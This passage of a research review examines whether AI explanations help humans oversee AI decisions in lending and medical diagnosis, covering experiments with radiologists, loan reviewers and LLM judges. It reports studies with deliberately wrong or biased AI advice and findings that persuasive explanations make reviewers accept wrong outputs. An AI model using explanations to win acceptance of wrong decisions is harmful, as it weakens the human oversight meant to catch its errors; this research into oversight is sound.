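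Pratama and Tseng found several errors in a single narrative by Phi-2, a very small model. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model predicted a 94 per cent risk of default. Phi-2 attributed the high risk to the applicant's age and income and the loan's purpose, all of which had lowered the predicted risk, and omitted the size of the loan, which had raised it most. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that instructing a model to stick to the scores doesn't guarantee that it will.

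Software can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the text. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that every feature named was among those supplied, that the narrative states each feature's direction correctly, and that it includes the most important feature. If a narrative fails, the bank would use a fixed template instead. An early checker in *How good is my story?* (2024) flagged 8 of 60 narratives, one of them wrongly. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) returns the errors to the writing model with corrections.

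### Do good write-ups help?

Written explanations can get high quality ratings even when they aren't based on attribution scores. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, produced 660 explanations of electricity forecasts and had two language models rate them out of 5. Explanations based on SHAP averaged 4.28, and those written without attribution scores averaged 4.24. Ratings for "accuracy", which the researchers defined as faithfulness to the scores supplied, were also close, at 4.53 for SHAP and 4.49 for explanations written without scores. A bank therefore can't use such ratings to judge whether its written explanations convey anything about the credit model.

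In May the same group tested usefulness directly in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), using forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity consumption. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained the forecasts for 60 weeks. The same two models then acted as judges, instructed to answer as people with little knowledge of statistics, and made 2,730 judgements across five experiments. The judges always saw the inputs, forecasts and SHAP scores, so the comparisons below differ only in whether they also saw the written explanations.

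| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error, in four bands | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, repeated for the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
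| Recognise unusual inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the gains is statistically significant. The first two rows give a sense of the noise, because the judges had the same information in both "without text" conditions and still scored 3.3 points apart. A modest benefit is still possible, especially in the third and fourth rows, where the margins of error are wide.

The repeated task included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. With the placebo, the judges were right 45.8 per cent of the time. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence, whatever its content.

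The results don't fully support that conclusion. The placebo's effect narrowly missed significance, and in the first experiment, adding text to the scores and the model's error statistics did not significantly raise confidence. The placebo could also include information that applied to any week, such as the model's usual error and some general reassurance, because the writers were prompted to cover how far to trust the forecast. In the published example, GPT-4o wrote that "you can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggested a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours, but the forecast was off by 33. A better placebo would leave out everything that applies to all weeks.

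The unusual inputs produced the clearest result. The researchers replaced earlier weeks' consumption with implausible figures, very low in winter and very high in summer, and ran the forecasting model and SHAP again. The explanations made the strange figures look sensible, and the judges detected half as many of the unreliable forecasts with the explanations as without them.

A bank could miss this kind of harm if it looked only at overall accuracy. Suppose 500 of 10,000 files contain unusual inputs, such as an income with an extra zero, and reviewers respond at the rates in the table. Without explanations, they correctly assess 9,175 files and catch 150 of the 500 unusual ones. With explanations, they correctly assess about 9,417 files because they raise fewer false alarms, but they catch only 75 of the unusual ones, so the number of unusual files they miss rises from 350 to 425.

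The judges in this study were language models and the data were about household electricity, so the result suggests a possible risk in finance but doesn't measure it. Loan officers might be more easily reassured than the judges, or they might notice a misplaced zero at once. Only experiments with people deciding on loans can establish which. Lukassen and colleagues recommend showing a separate alert for unusual inputs before the explanation. The alert would be easy to add and wouldn't depend on the language model detecting a problem.

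### Training a model to explain its decisions

The model that makes the decision can also be trained to explain it better. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using US mortgage applications from 2024. The model writes out its reasoning, then a short explanation, and finally its decision. It first learned from examples written by GPT-5. It then produced several responses to each application, and training reinforced those that reached the lender's actual decision. A further stage rewarded messages to applicants for being polite and easy to read.

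When writing for loan officers, the trained model matched the lender's decision 84.5 per cent of the time, up from 62.7 per cent before training. GPT-5, which had no training on these decisions, matched it 63.9 per cent of the time, and XGBoost, a statistical method, 87.5 per cent. Approving every applicant would have matched about 75 per cent of the decisions. Because the score measures agreement with the lender, a model can score well by copying the lender's mistakes or prejudices.

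Three loan professionals each reviewed ten applications, comparing the model's explanations from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's in 24 of 30 comparisons. Another 108 people, recruited online, judged messages to applicants. They preferred the trained model's messages in 78 per cent of 536 comparisons and rated them more trustworthy (4.14 out of 5, versus 3.74). But the trained model also made better decisions, so raters may have been responding partly to its decisions rather than its explanations.

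Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were faithful. Rewarding correct decisions may favour explanations that help to produce them, but an explanation that comes before a decision does not necessarily influence it, and the same is true of a chain of thought. A direct test would be to change the explanation and check whether the decision changes.

The published figures imply that, after the training for politeness, the model approved about 60 per cent of the applications that lenders had refused, up from about 30 per cent. Cheng and colleagues play down this side effect. They write that the training changed the style without materially altering the decisions, and the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, did stay at 0.893. The version that writes to applicants would approve about 87 per cent of all applications and the version for loan officers about 74 per cent,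 so for at least one application in eight, the applicant and the loan officer would receive explanations of opposite decisions.

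## Experiments with clinicians

In experiments with doctors, researchers know the right diagnosis and control what each doctor sees, so they can count how often doctors reject a wrong recommendation.

### Wrong suggestions before language models

Radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding in the breast is. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

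| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Part of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions could come from the right ones helping them. The first ten suggestions were also correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

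AI output may also make people check less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and they looked at these cases less. However, the study wasn't about explanations.

False alarms from AI can also influence clinicians' readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging blood vessels) on brain scans. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. With so few readers, the difference between this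 result and Dratsch's may be due as much to the individuals as to the task.

A model can also be systematically wrong. *An Exploratory Study* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues (2023) deliberately biased a model against groups such as elderly and obese patients, and clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when they used it.

The usual explanation for an image model is a heat map. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant. These averages don't show whether the maps helped when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help. In *Cognitive reshaping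 and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Language models can give reasons in words, which a radiologist can compare with the scan and with what they know about the disease. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether this helps. The 101 US radiologists who took part had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and each diagnosed the same 20 patients online, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

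The cases came from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had a short description, averaging 55 words, and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups:

- 24 radiologists had no help from a language model.
- 24 saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, with little or no explanation.
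- 30 saw five possible diagnoses from GPT-4, ranked by likelihood, with a short justification for each.
- 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues left GPT-4's mistakes in place, so the errors were the model's own.

Seeing step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

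The 12.2 points are the combined effect of a diagnosis and its explanation. The 7.2 points matter more for human oversight, because a hospital that already shows its radiologists the model's diagnosis has to decide whether to add the reasoning. The 7.2-point estimate is much less certain, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

In the single-diagnosis group, GPT-4's text sometimes included a brief rationale or a paraphrase of the case. It averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step version. So the experiment compares a long explanation with a very short one, rather than with none.

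### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly (80 per cent) when it reasoned step by step and 15 (75 per cent) when it gave a single diagnosis. This difference alone would have raised the accuracy of radiologists who copied every answer by five percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways, with different results. They first used a regression to control for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the benefit remained. The coefficient for step-by-step reasoning over a single diagnosis was 0.504, so the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high. A radiologist with a 75 per cent chance of being right when shown a single diagnosis would have about an 83 per cent chance when shown step-by-step reasoning.

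In the second, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists were right in 77.6 per cent of these cases without help, 89.6 per cent with a single diagnosis, 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8 per cent with the ranked list. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

Spitzer and colleagues point out that this method discards cases in which the model's help made a larger difference. The percentages are consistent with the method keeping eight of the 20 cases. GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all eight, because the radiologists with the list could hardly have scored 96 per cent if GPT-4 had misled them in even one. The restricted comparison therefore shows only how well radiologists did with good advice, not whether the reasoning helped them reject bad advice.

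The best evidence on that is how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the ranked list, the figures show how often they agreed with the top diagnosis.

| What GPT-4 got right | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis only | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Explanation only | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
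| Neither | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice 30.4 per cent of the time and a single diagnosis 30.6 per cent of the time. Given the group sizes, that is 28 of 92 decisions about four patients and 22 of 72 decisions about three. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors.

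Step-by-step reasoning had its clearest advantage over a single diagnosis when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation. Radiologists accepted 94.0 per cent of these diagnoses with the reasoning and 81.2 per cent without it. Accepting more correct diagnoses benefits patients, but the increase could come from persuasion, which would be harmful if it led radiologists to accept a wrong diagnosis.

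Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors". Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list.

Spitzer and colleagues didn't ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, so some of these matches may be mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in different formats, and some may have been more convincing than others.

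Other adjustments also weaken the case for adding the reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues controlled for the radiologists' experience, expertise and IT skills, the advantage of reasoning over a single diagnosis was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Controlling instead for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers shrank the advantage from 7.2 points to 2.5. This second adjustment may be too strict, because if reasoning works by giving radiologists more to read and making them take longer over it, controlling for time and length removes part of its real effect.

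### The ranked list

Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses from GPT-4 followed the top one 63 to 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. It was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was second on the list. Doctors might be expected to handle a list better than other formats because it resembles a differential diagnosis, the set of candidate conditions that they routinely draw up themselves. The FDA's criteria for unregulated software also favour a list of options over a single answer.

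Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. They cite research from the 1970s in which people underestimated how much was missing from fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. This could explain why radiologists missed a diagnosis that wasn't on the list, but not why they would prefer the first diagnosis to the second. Radiologists may have treated the ranking as a recommendation, and showing them an unranked list would be a simple way to test this.

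Despite these differences, the radiologists rated the model's help as similarly useful in all three formats. A hospital that chose a format by satisfaction survey would therefore have had no reason to avoid the list.

### Deliberately wrong advice

GPT-4 made only a few mistakes in that experiment. Researchers who plant errors can study many more, and can give some doctors correct advice and others wrong advice on the same case.

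One possible safeguard is to teach doctors how language models fail. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of physicians who had taken training in AI literacy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the training did not fully protect them from being misled by a language model's wrong advice. Sánchez classes the evidence of harm from relying on AI as preliminary, since it comes from single studies or weaker designs. Still, the result raises a concern about the EU's AI Act, which relies on overseers being aware of automation bias.

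Liu and colleagues describe a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support lowered accuracy significantly below what participants achieved without AI. This comparison with unaided work, which Dratsch's experiment lacked, indicates that wrong advice can be worse than no advice.

The role of training is clearest in a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents, who are doctors training as specialists, read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports written by ChatGPT. Each report came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a statement interpreting it. Every estimate had a right and a wrong version, which differed by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident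 saw only one version of each.

The ten early-stage residents were in their first three years. The ten advanced residents were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a breast imaging rotation. The table shows how often they chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening a year later.

| Residents and cases | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
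| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced, cancers only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

A falsely reassuring estimate cut the number of cancers that early-stage residents managed correctly from 23 in 25 to 12 in 25. The advanced residents were almost unaffected. Their apparent improvement on cancers is a difference of two decisions and is probably due to chance.

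The early-stage residents did have some doubts when the AI was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in its estimate was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong, while the advanced residents' median fell from 5 to 1. The early-stage residents seem to have suspected an error without being sure enough to act on it. An explanation might help a reviewer in that position by pointing to the finding that didn't fit, or it might persuade them to dismiss a correct doubt. The simulation can't show which, because the residents received a risk estimate and a short interpretation, not an argument.

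These advanced residents withstood wrong advice that swayed Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, probably partly because the tasks differed. The residents read a written report that already described the findings, so a low risk estimate next to a description of a suspicious mass was an obvious contradiction. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the image themselves, and a wrong rating could influence what they thought they saw, which made errors harder to spot than a conflict between two texts. The simulation's results may therefore apply more to a doctor checking a model's advice against a colleague's report than to a radiologist alone with a scan.

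The study also had only ten residents at each level, all judged against the consensus of two radiologists who had helped design the cases, so it can't establish how much protection a rotation provides. Spitzer and colleagues tested qualified specialists and found that explanation format had broadly similar effects on those with more and less than 12 years of experience in radiology.

### What an override is worth when the model is better

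Experience protects patients only if the doctor's own answer is likely to be right. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a comparison in which the AI far outperformed the doctors. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, describes a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step, choosing questions and tests. According to an earlier report on the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the researchers converted 304 difficult published cases into simulated encounters, in which another language model held the patient's information and released it only when the doctor or the AI asked for it.

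The AI diagnosed 83 per cent of these cases correctly, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet and 22 per cent for those without references. On cases from an emergency-admissions database, the AI scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. Park (2026) reports these figures in the Korean outlet iNews24 and notes TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists and internists, while in a real hospital specialists or a team would handle cases this hard.

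The physicians did not review the AI's diagnoses, so the study doesn't measure oversight. But its figures can go into the arithmetic of oversight. Suppose a generalist reviews the AI on the hardest cases and, after rejecting a wrong diagnosis, finds the right one 36 per cent of the time. The reviewer then breaks even when

*w*/*r* = 0.83 / (0.17 × 0.36) ≈ 13.6

So the generalist must be almost 14 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. For the emergency cases, where the AI was 80 per cent accurate and the physician 47 per cent, the required ratio is about 8.5. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70 per cent of wrong diagnoses and 6 to 9 per cent of right ones, a ratio of roughly 8 to 12. A generalist who could tell right from wrong diagnoses that well would leave the AI's accuracy about the same on the emergency cases and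 lower it on the hardest ones.

The assumption about replacements could be wrong in either direction. Cases that the AI gets wrong may also be harder for the doctor, or the AI may make odd mistakes that a doctor would easily correct. Spitzer's results give some idea for radiology. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning and rejected most of its errors. The rates at which these radiologists rejected right and wrong diagnoses imply that they replaced at most about half of the rejected errors with the correct diagnosis, so they often noticed that an answer was wrong without finding the right one.

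This suggests that the generalist could override the model by ordering another test or passing the case to a specialist, instead of substituting their own diagnosis. If this led to the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time, the ratio needed on the hardest cases would fall from 13.6 to about 6. An explanation would then only have to help the generalist recognise a doubtful case. This approach would cause delay and extra work, including when the generalist doubts a correct diagnosis.

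Doctors can also lose the benefit of a good model by ignoring its advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, Sánchez reports. The physicians could ask the model for reasons and still gained almost nothing. They may have rejected good advice or asked the wrong questions, but the scores don't show which. For a hospital with such a model, a reviewer who rejects too much of its advice could be a bigger problem than one who accepts too much.

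### What vignettes leave out

Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, which are short prepared cases with a known answer. The radiologists in Spitzer's study worked through 20 vignettes with no upper time limit. On a busy shift, a radiologist has a queue, interruptions and a report to dictate for each scan. Because a 189-word explanation takes time to read, some would probably skim the reasoning or skip to the diagnosis, which would reduce both the benefits and the harms of the explanation.

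No patient was harmed if a participant was wrong, and nobody had to answer for the decision. Real responsibility could make doctors check more. Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. Responsibility could also make doctors more defensive. They may find it harder to justify overriding a correct AI diagnosis than accepting a wrong one, particularly if the AI's written reasons are in the patient's record.

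Doctors in these experiments also couldn't examine the patient, compare an earlier scan or phone the colleague who had ordered it. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's explanation, so it may be what a reviewer most needs to catch an error. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, raised a related objection to another 2026 study, in which a language model outperformed doctors. He says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

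*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study set closer to practice, in which physicians received spoken AI suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient and forming their own ideas. This timing makes independent judgement harder to protect than in a vignette study, where the facts are fixed in advance. The AI's suggestion can influence which questions the doctor asks, and therefore what evidence is available to contradict the AI.

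The AI models in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. The suggestions were wrong for 30 per cent of Dratsch's main set of mammograms and half of the breast-imaging cases, and GPT-4's single diagnoses were wrong for a quarter of Spitzer's patients. Errors this frequent gave participants good reason to keep checking. They would have had much less reason to check a model that errs once in 50 cases, so the override rates may be higher than the same doctors would achieve with a better model in daily use.

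## Experiments with lending decisions

Anyone can read an applicant's income and debts and form an opinion, so researchers often study loan decisions with members of the public as participants. Two of the three experiments below did this. The participants in the third were bankers and recruiters, but its AI gave no written reasons.

### Questioning an assistant about a loan

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) gave 306 online workers ten loan applications each in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means explainable AI). The workers first judged on their own whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The model was right about seven of the ten applicants.

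The first group saw only the prediction. The other four could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for running the model on an altered application. The second group used a dashboard with a tab for each kind. The third had a scripted conversation, in which they picked questions from buttons and menus. The fourth had a similar conversation that steered them towards the three features they had named as decisive in their first answer. The fifth could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which chose an explanation method and put the result into words.

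| Group | Average time | Agreed with the model | Switched when only the model was right | Held firm when only they were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 22 min | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted conversation | 52 min | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Steered conversation | 45 min | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model conversation | 62 min | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

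Every form of explanation made people agree with the model more, and none significantly improved accuracy. People who could question the language model gave up a correct answer in about nine out of ten cases when the model contradicted it, significantly more often than people who used the dashboard.

The table can also be used to calculate how often each group rejected right and wrong predictions. Let *r* be the share of right predictions a group rejected and *w* the share of wrong ones. Because the model is right 70 per cent of the time and there are only two possible answers, the group's accuracy is 0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3*w*, and its agreement with the model is 0.7(1 − *r*) + 0.3(1 − *w*). By this calculation, people who saw only the prediction rejected 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 24 per cent of the right ones. People with the dashboard rejected 15 per cent of the wrong ones and 14 per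 cent of the right ones. People with the language model rejected right predictions more often than wrong ones, at about 13 and 7 per cent. All five groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every prediction.

Persuasion may not explain all of this. He and colleagues chose the three errors themselves, and the model was highly confident about two of them. Participants may have made some of the same mistakes before they saw the prediction. The "held firm" column leaves those cases out, but it covers at most three loans per person. The researchers added the language-model group later, as a follow-up they had not preregistered. Because participants were not randomly assigned to that group, they may have differed systematically from the others.

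The abstract reports that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference in either. On one of three trust scales, where participants rated how understandable and predictable the system seemed, the dashboard and scripted groups scored higher than people who saw only the prediction. The language-model group did not score significantly higher on any of the scales, although its members relied heavily on the model.

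For a more objective measure of understanding, He and colleagues compared the three features that participants said had decided their own answer with the model's SHAP ranking. The language-model group scored lowest. The score partly measures agreement, since someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would also score low. But this group gave the model's answer as often as any other group, so they seem to have adopted its conclusions without its reasons.

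### Why asking questions need not create doubt

The assistant in this experiment could only describe the model, whereas a colleague might tell a loan officer something new about the applicant. If the model had misjudged an applicant, the SHAP scores, the reversed prediction and the altered application would all reflect the same misjudgement. Someone who consulted all three might mistakenly feel they had checked the prediction three times.

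The 61 people in the language-model group typed 1,946 messages, around three per loan. About 40 per cent were questions the interface had suggested. Some people asked for the assistant's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. The assistant's answers were not an independent second opinion, because it worked from the same explanations of the prediction that people already had. None of this required people to look for a reason the model might be wrong.

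He and colleagues blame the illusion of explanatory depth, though they didn't test for it directly. Their evidence is that people who found the explanations more useful, or felt they understood the features better, were less likely to keep a correct answer. But people who are generally inclined to trust automation also gave higher ratings and gave in to the AI more often, so that trust could explain some of the link.

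Participants had little financial reason to be critical, since they received £4 plus 5p for each correct decision. The study was meant to take half an hour, but the language-model group spent an average of 62 minutes on it. Some of that time was compulsory because the interface required people to view at least two kinds of explanation per loan. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, so a loan officer with more to lose might use the same assistant more carefully. However, an officer with forty files to review could hardly spend several minutes questioning it about each one.

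### Which explanation helps, and whom?

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared types of explanation using the same public set of loan applications. The 288 online participants practised on eight loans with feedback, then decided another eight without it. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups each saw all this and one kind of explanation: three similar applications, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals.

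Counterfactuals came closest to a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. Compared with having no AI, they raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of about 1.5, enough to take someone from 50 to 60 per cent accuracy, but the result missed the study's strict threshold (*p* = 0.015, against a limit of 0.01). SHAP charts, which Cau and Spano had expected to do best, had a slightly smaller effect and were further from the threshold. Both comparisons combine the effect of the prediction with that of the explanation. The study found no difference in accuracy between the groups that had AI, so it gives no good evidence that adding counterfactuals to a prediction helps.

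Cau and Spano also split the loans by whether the AI was right. They estimated that counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, less 0.84 when the AI was right, and concluded that counterfactuals help overall but can confuse people when the AI is already right. If the regression was set up in the usual way, though, 0.87 is the effect on loans the AI got wrong. Counterfactuals would then more than double the odds of a correct decision on those loans and barely change them on the others, which is the pattern oversight needs. However, this analysis came after the main results and rests on three wrong predictions, so it justifies another experiment but not a new interface. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts.

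The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would follow a prediction, and made the decision feel easier. But it was a bad guide to accuracy, because Cau and Spano had selected the eight loans so that the AI was right on two of the four where it was confident and three of the four where it wasn't. Averaged over the loans, the people with AI followed 77 per cent of its wrong predictions and 69 per cent of its right ones. They were right about 52 per cent of the time, while the AI was right on 62.5 per cent of these loans. Following the AI's stated confidence would have been sensible if it had been accurate.

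The study also measured "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This is a preference, although the paper's title refers to "capabilities". The half of participants who scored higher were no more accurate with explanations (*p* = 0.78) and found the decisions no easier. The researchers had expected lower scorers to skip the explanation and rely on the AI's prediction and confidence, but both halves said that the applicant's details mattered most to them, then the explanation, then the information about the AI. These rankings are self-reports, and they fit poorly with how strongly the AI's confidence affected what participants did.

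### Bankers with a fair and a discriminatory system

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a European Commission experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, about half of whom worked in banking. The experiment tests human review without reasons written by a language model. The professionals saw grades for each characteristic of an applicant instead.

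The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant decided how much to return to the lender from a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300. They returned 108 on average. For the hiring task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Months later, the professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. The professionals knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a short questionnaire about motivation, which stood in for an interview. They earned money according to what one of their chosen applicants had returned or achieved.

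Some professionals chose alone, while others had advice from one of two systems. The "generic" system used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" system left out gender and nationality and was less accurate, with 84.5 per cent accuracy for lending compared with 91.7 per cent for the generic system. The researchers told people which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how much gender and nationality had counted towards each applicant's grade.

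EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that overseers were just as likely to follow the AI system's advice whether or not the system was fair. An earlier summary by EU Policy Lab (2024) says they "largely ignored AI advice". The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the system's advice, whether it was the fair or the unfair one.

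The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those using the fair system did not, and those using the generic one discriminated against women. Users of the generic system also discriminated against Italians, while the fair system did not remove bias by nationality.

A reviewer can reject much of the advice they receive and still fail as a safeguard. To stop the discrimination, the professionals would have had to reject the generic system's advice mainly where gender or nationality had decided it. They didn't, even though they could see the grades for gender and nationality and had read the warning. This is evidence against the idea that disclosing a model's reasons is enough. But they also had a financial reason to follow the more accurate system and nothing to gain from being fair, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave if their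 employer checked for discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair system could make a prejudiced reviewer more effective. Suppose a woman would score 7 and a man 6, and the reviewer prefers men unless a woman is at least 2 points better. A reviewer who sees accurate scores always picks the man, but one who doesn't might overestimate the woman's lead and choose her. They found no sign of this effect. People's own preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they used either system or none.

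Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the power to intervene but not always the intention. They thought they could judge individual circumstances better than an AI, and doubted that it could rate an interview. They also wanted guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 people, but their answers suggest why a duty of oversight, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, may achieve little if the employer's own rules conflict with it.

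### What counts as a correct loan decision

The experiments differed in how they marked decisions right or wrong. In the two online studies, a decision was right if it matched the lender's original decision on an old application, so a participant who spotted a mistake by the lender would lose the bonus of 5p or 12p. The Commission's experiment had a more reliable standard, because the researchers knew what every applicant had returned, including those whom nobody chose. But its borrowers could always afford to repay, whereas real borrowers also default because they lose a job or fall ill, which has little to do with how trustworthy they are.

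Whether a real loan is repaid is only partial evidence of whether the lending decision was right. Suppose a bank loses money on any group of borrowers with more than a 10 per cent chance of default, and an applicant's true chance is 20 per cent, so an officer is right to refuse. If the bank lends anyway, the applicant has an 80 per cent chance of repaying, which would make the refusal look like a mistake. If the bank refuses, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A radiologist's diagnosis can usually be checked against a biopsy or a later scan, but a loan decision can be judged fairly only together with many others, and only if the bank also lends to some of the people it would normally refuse.

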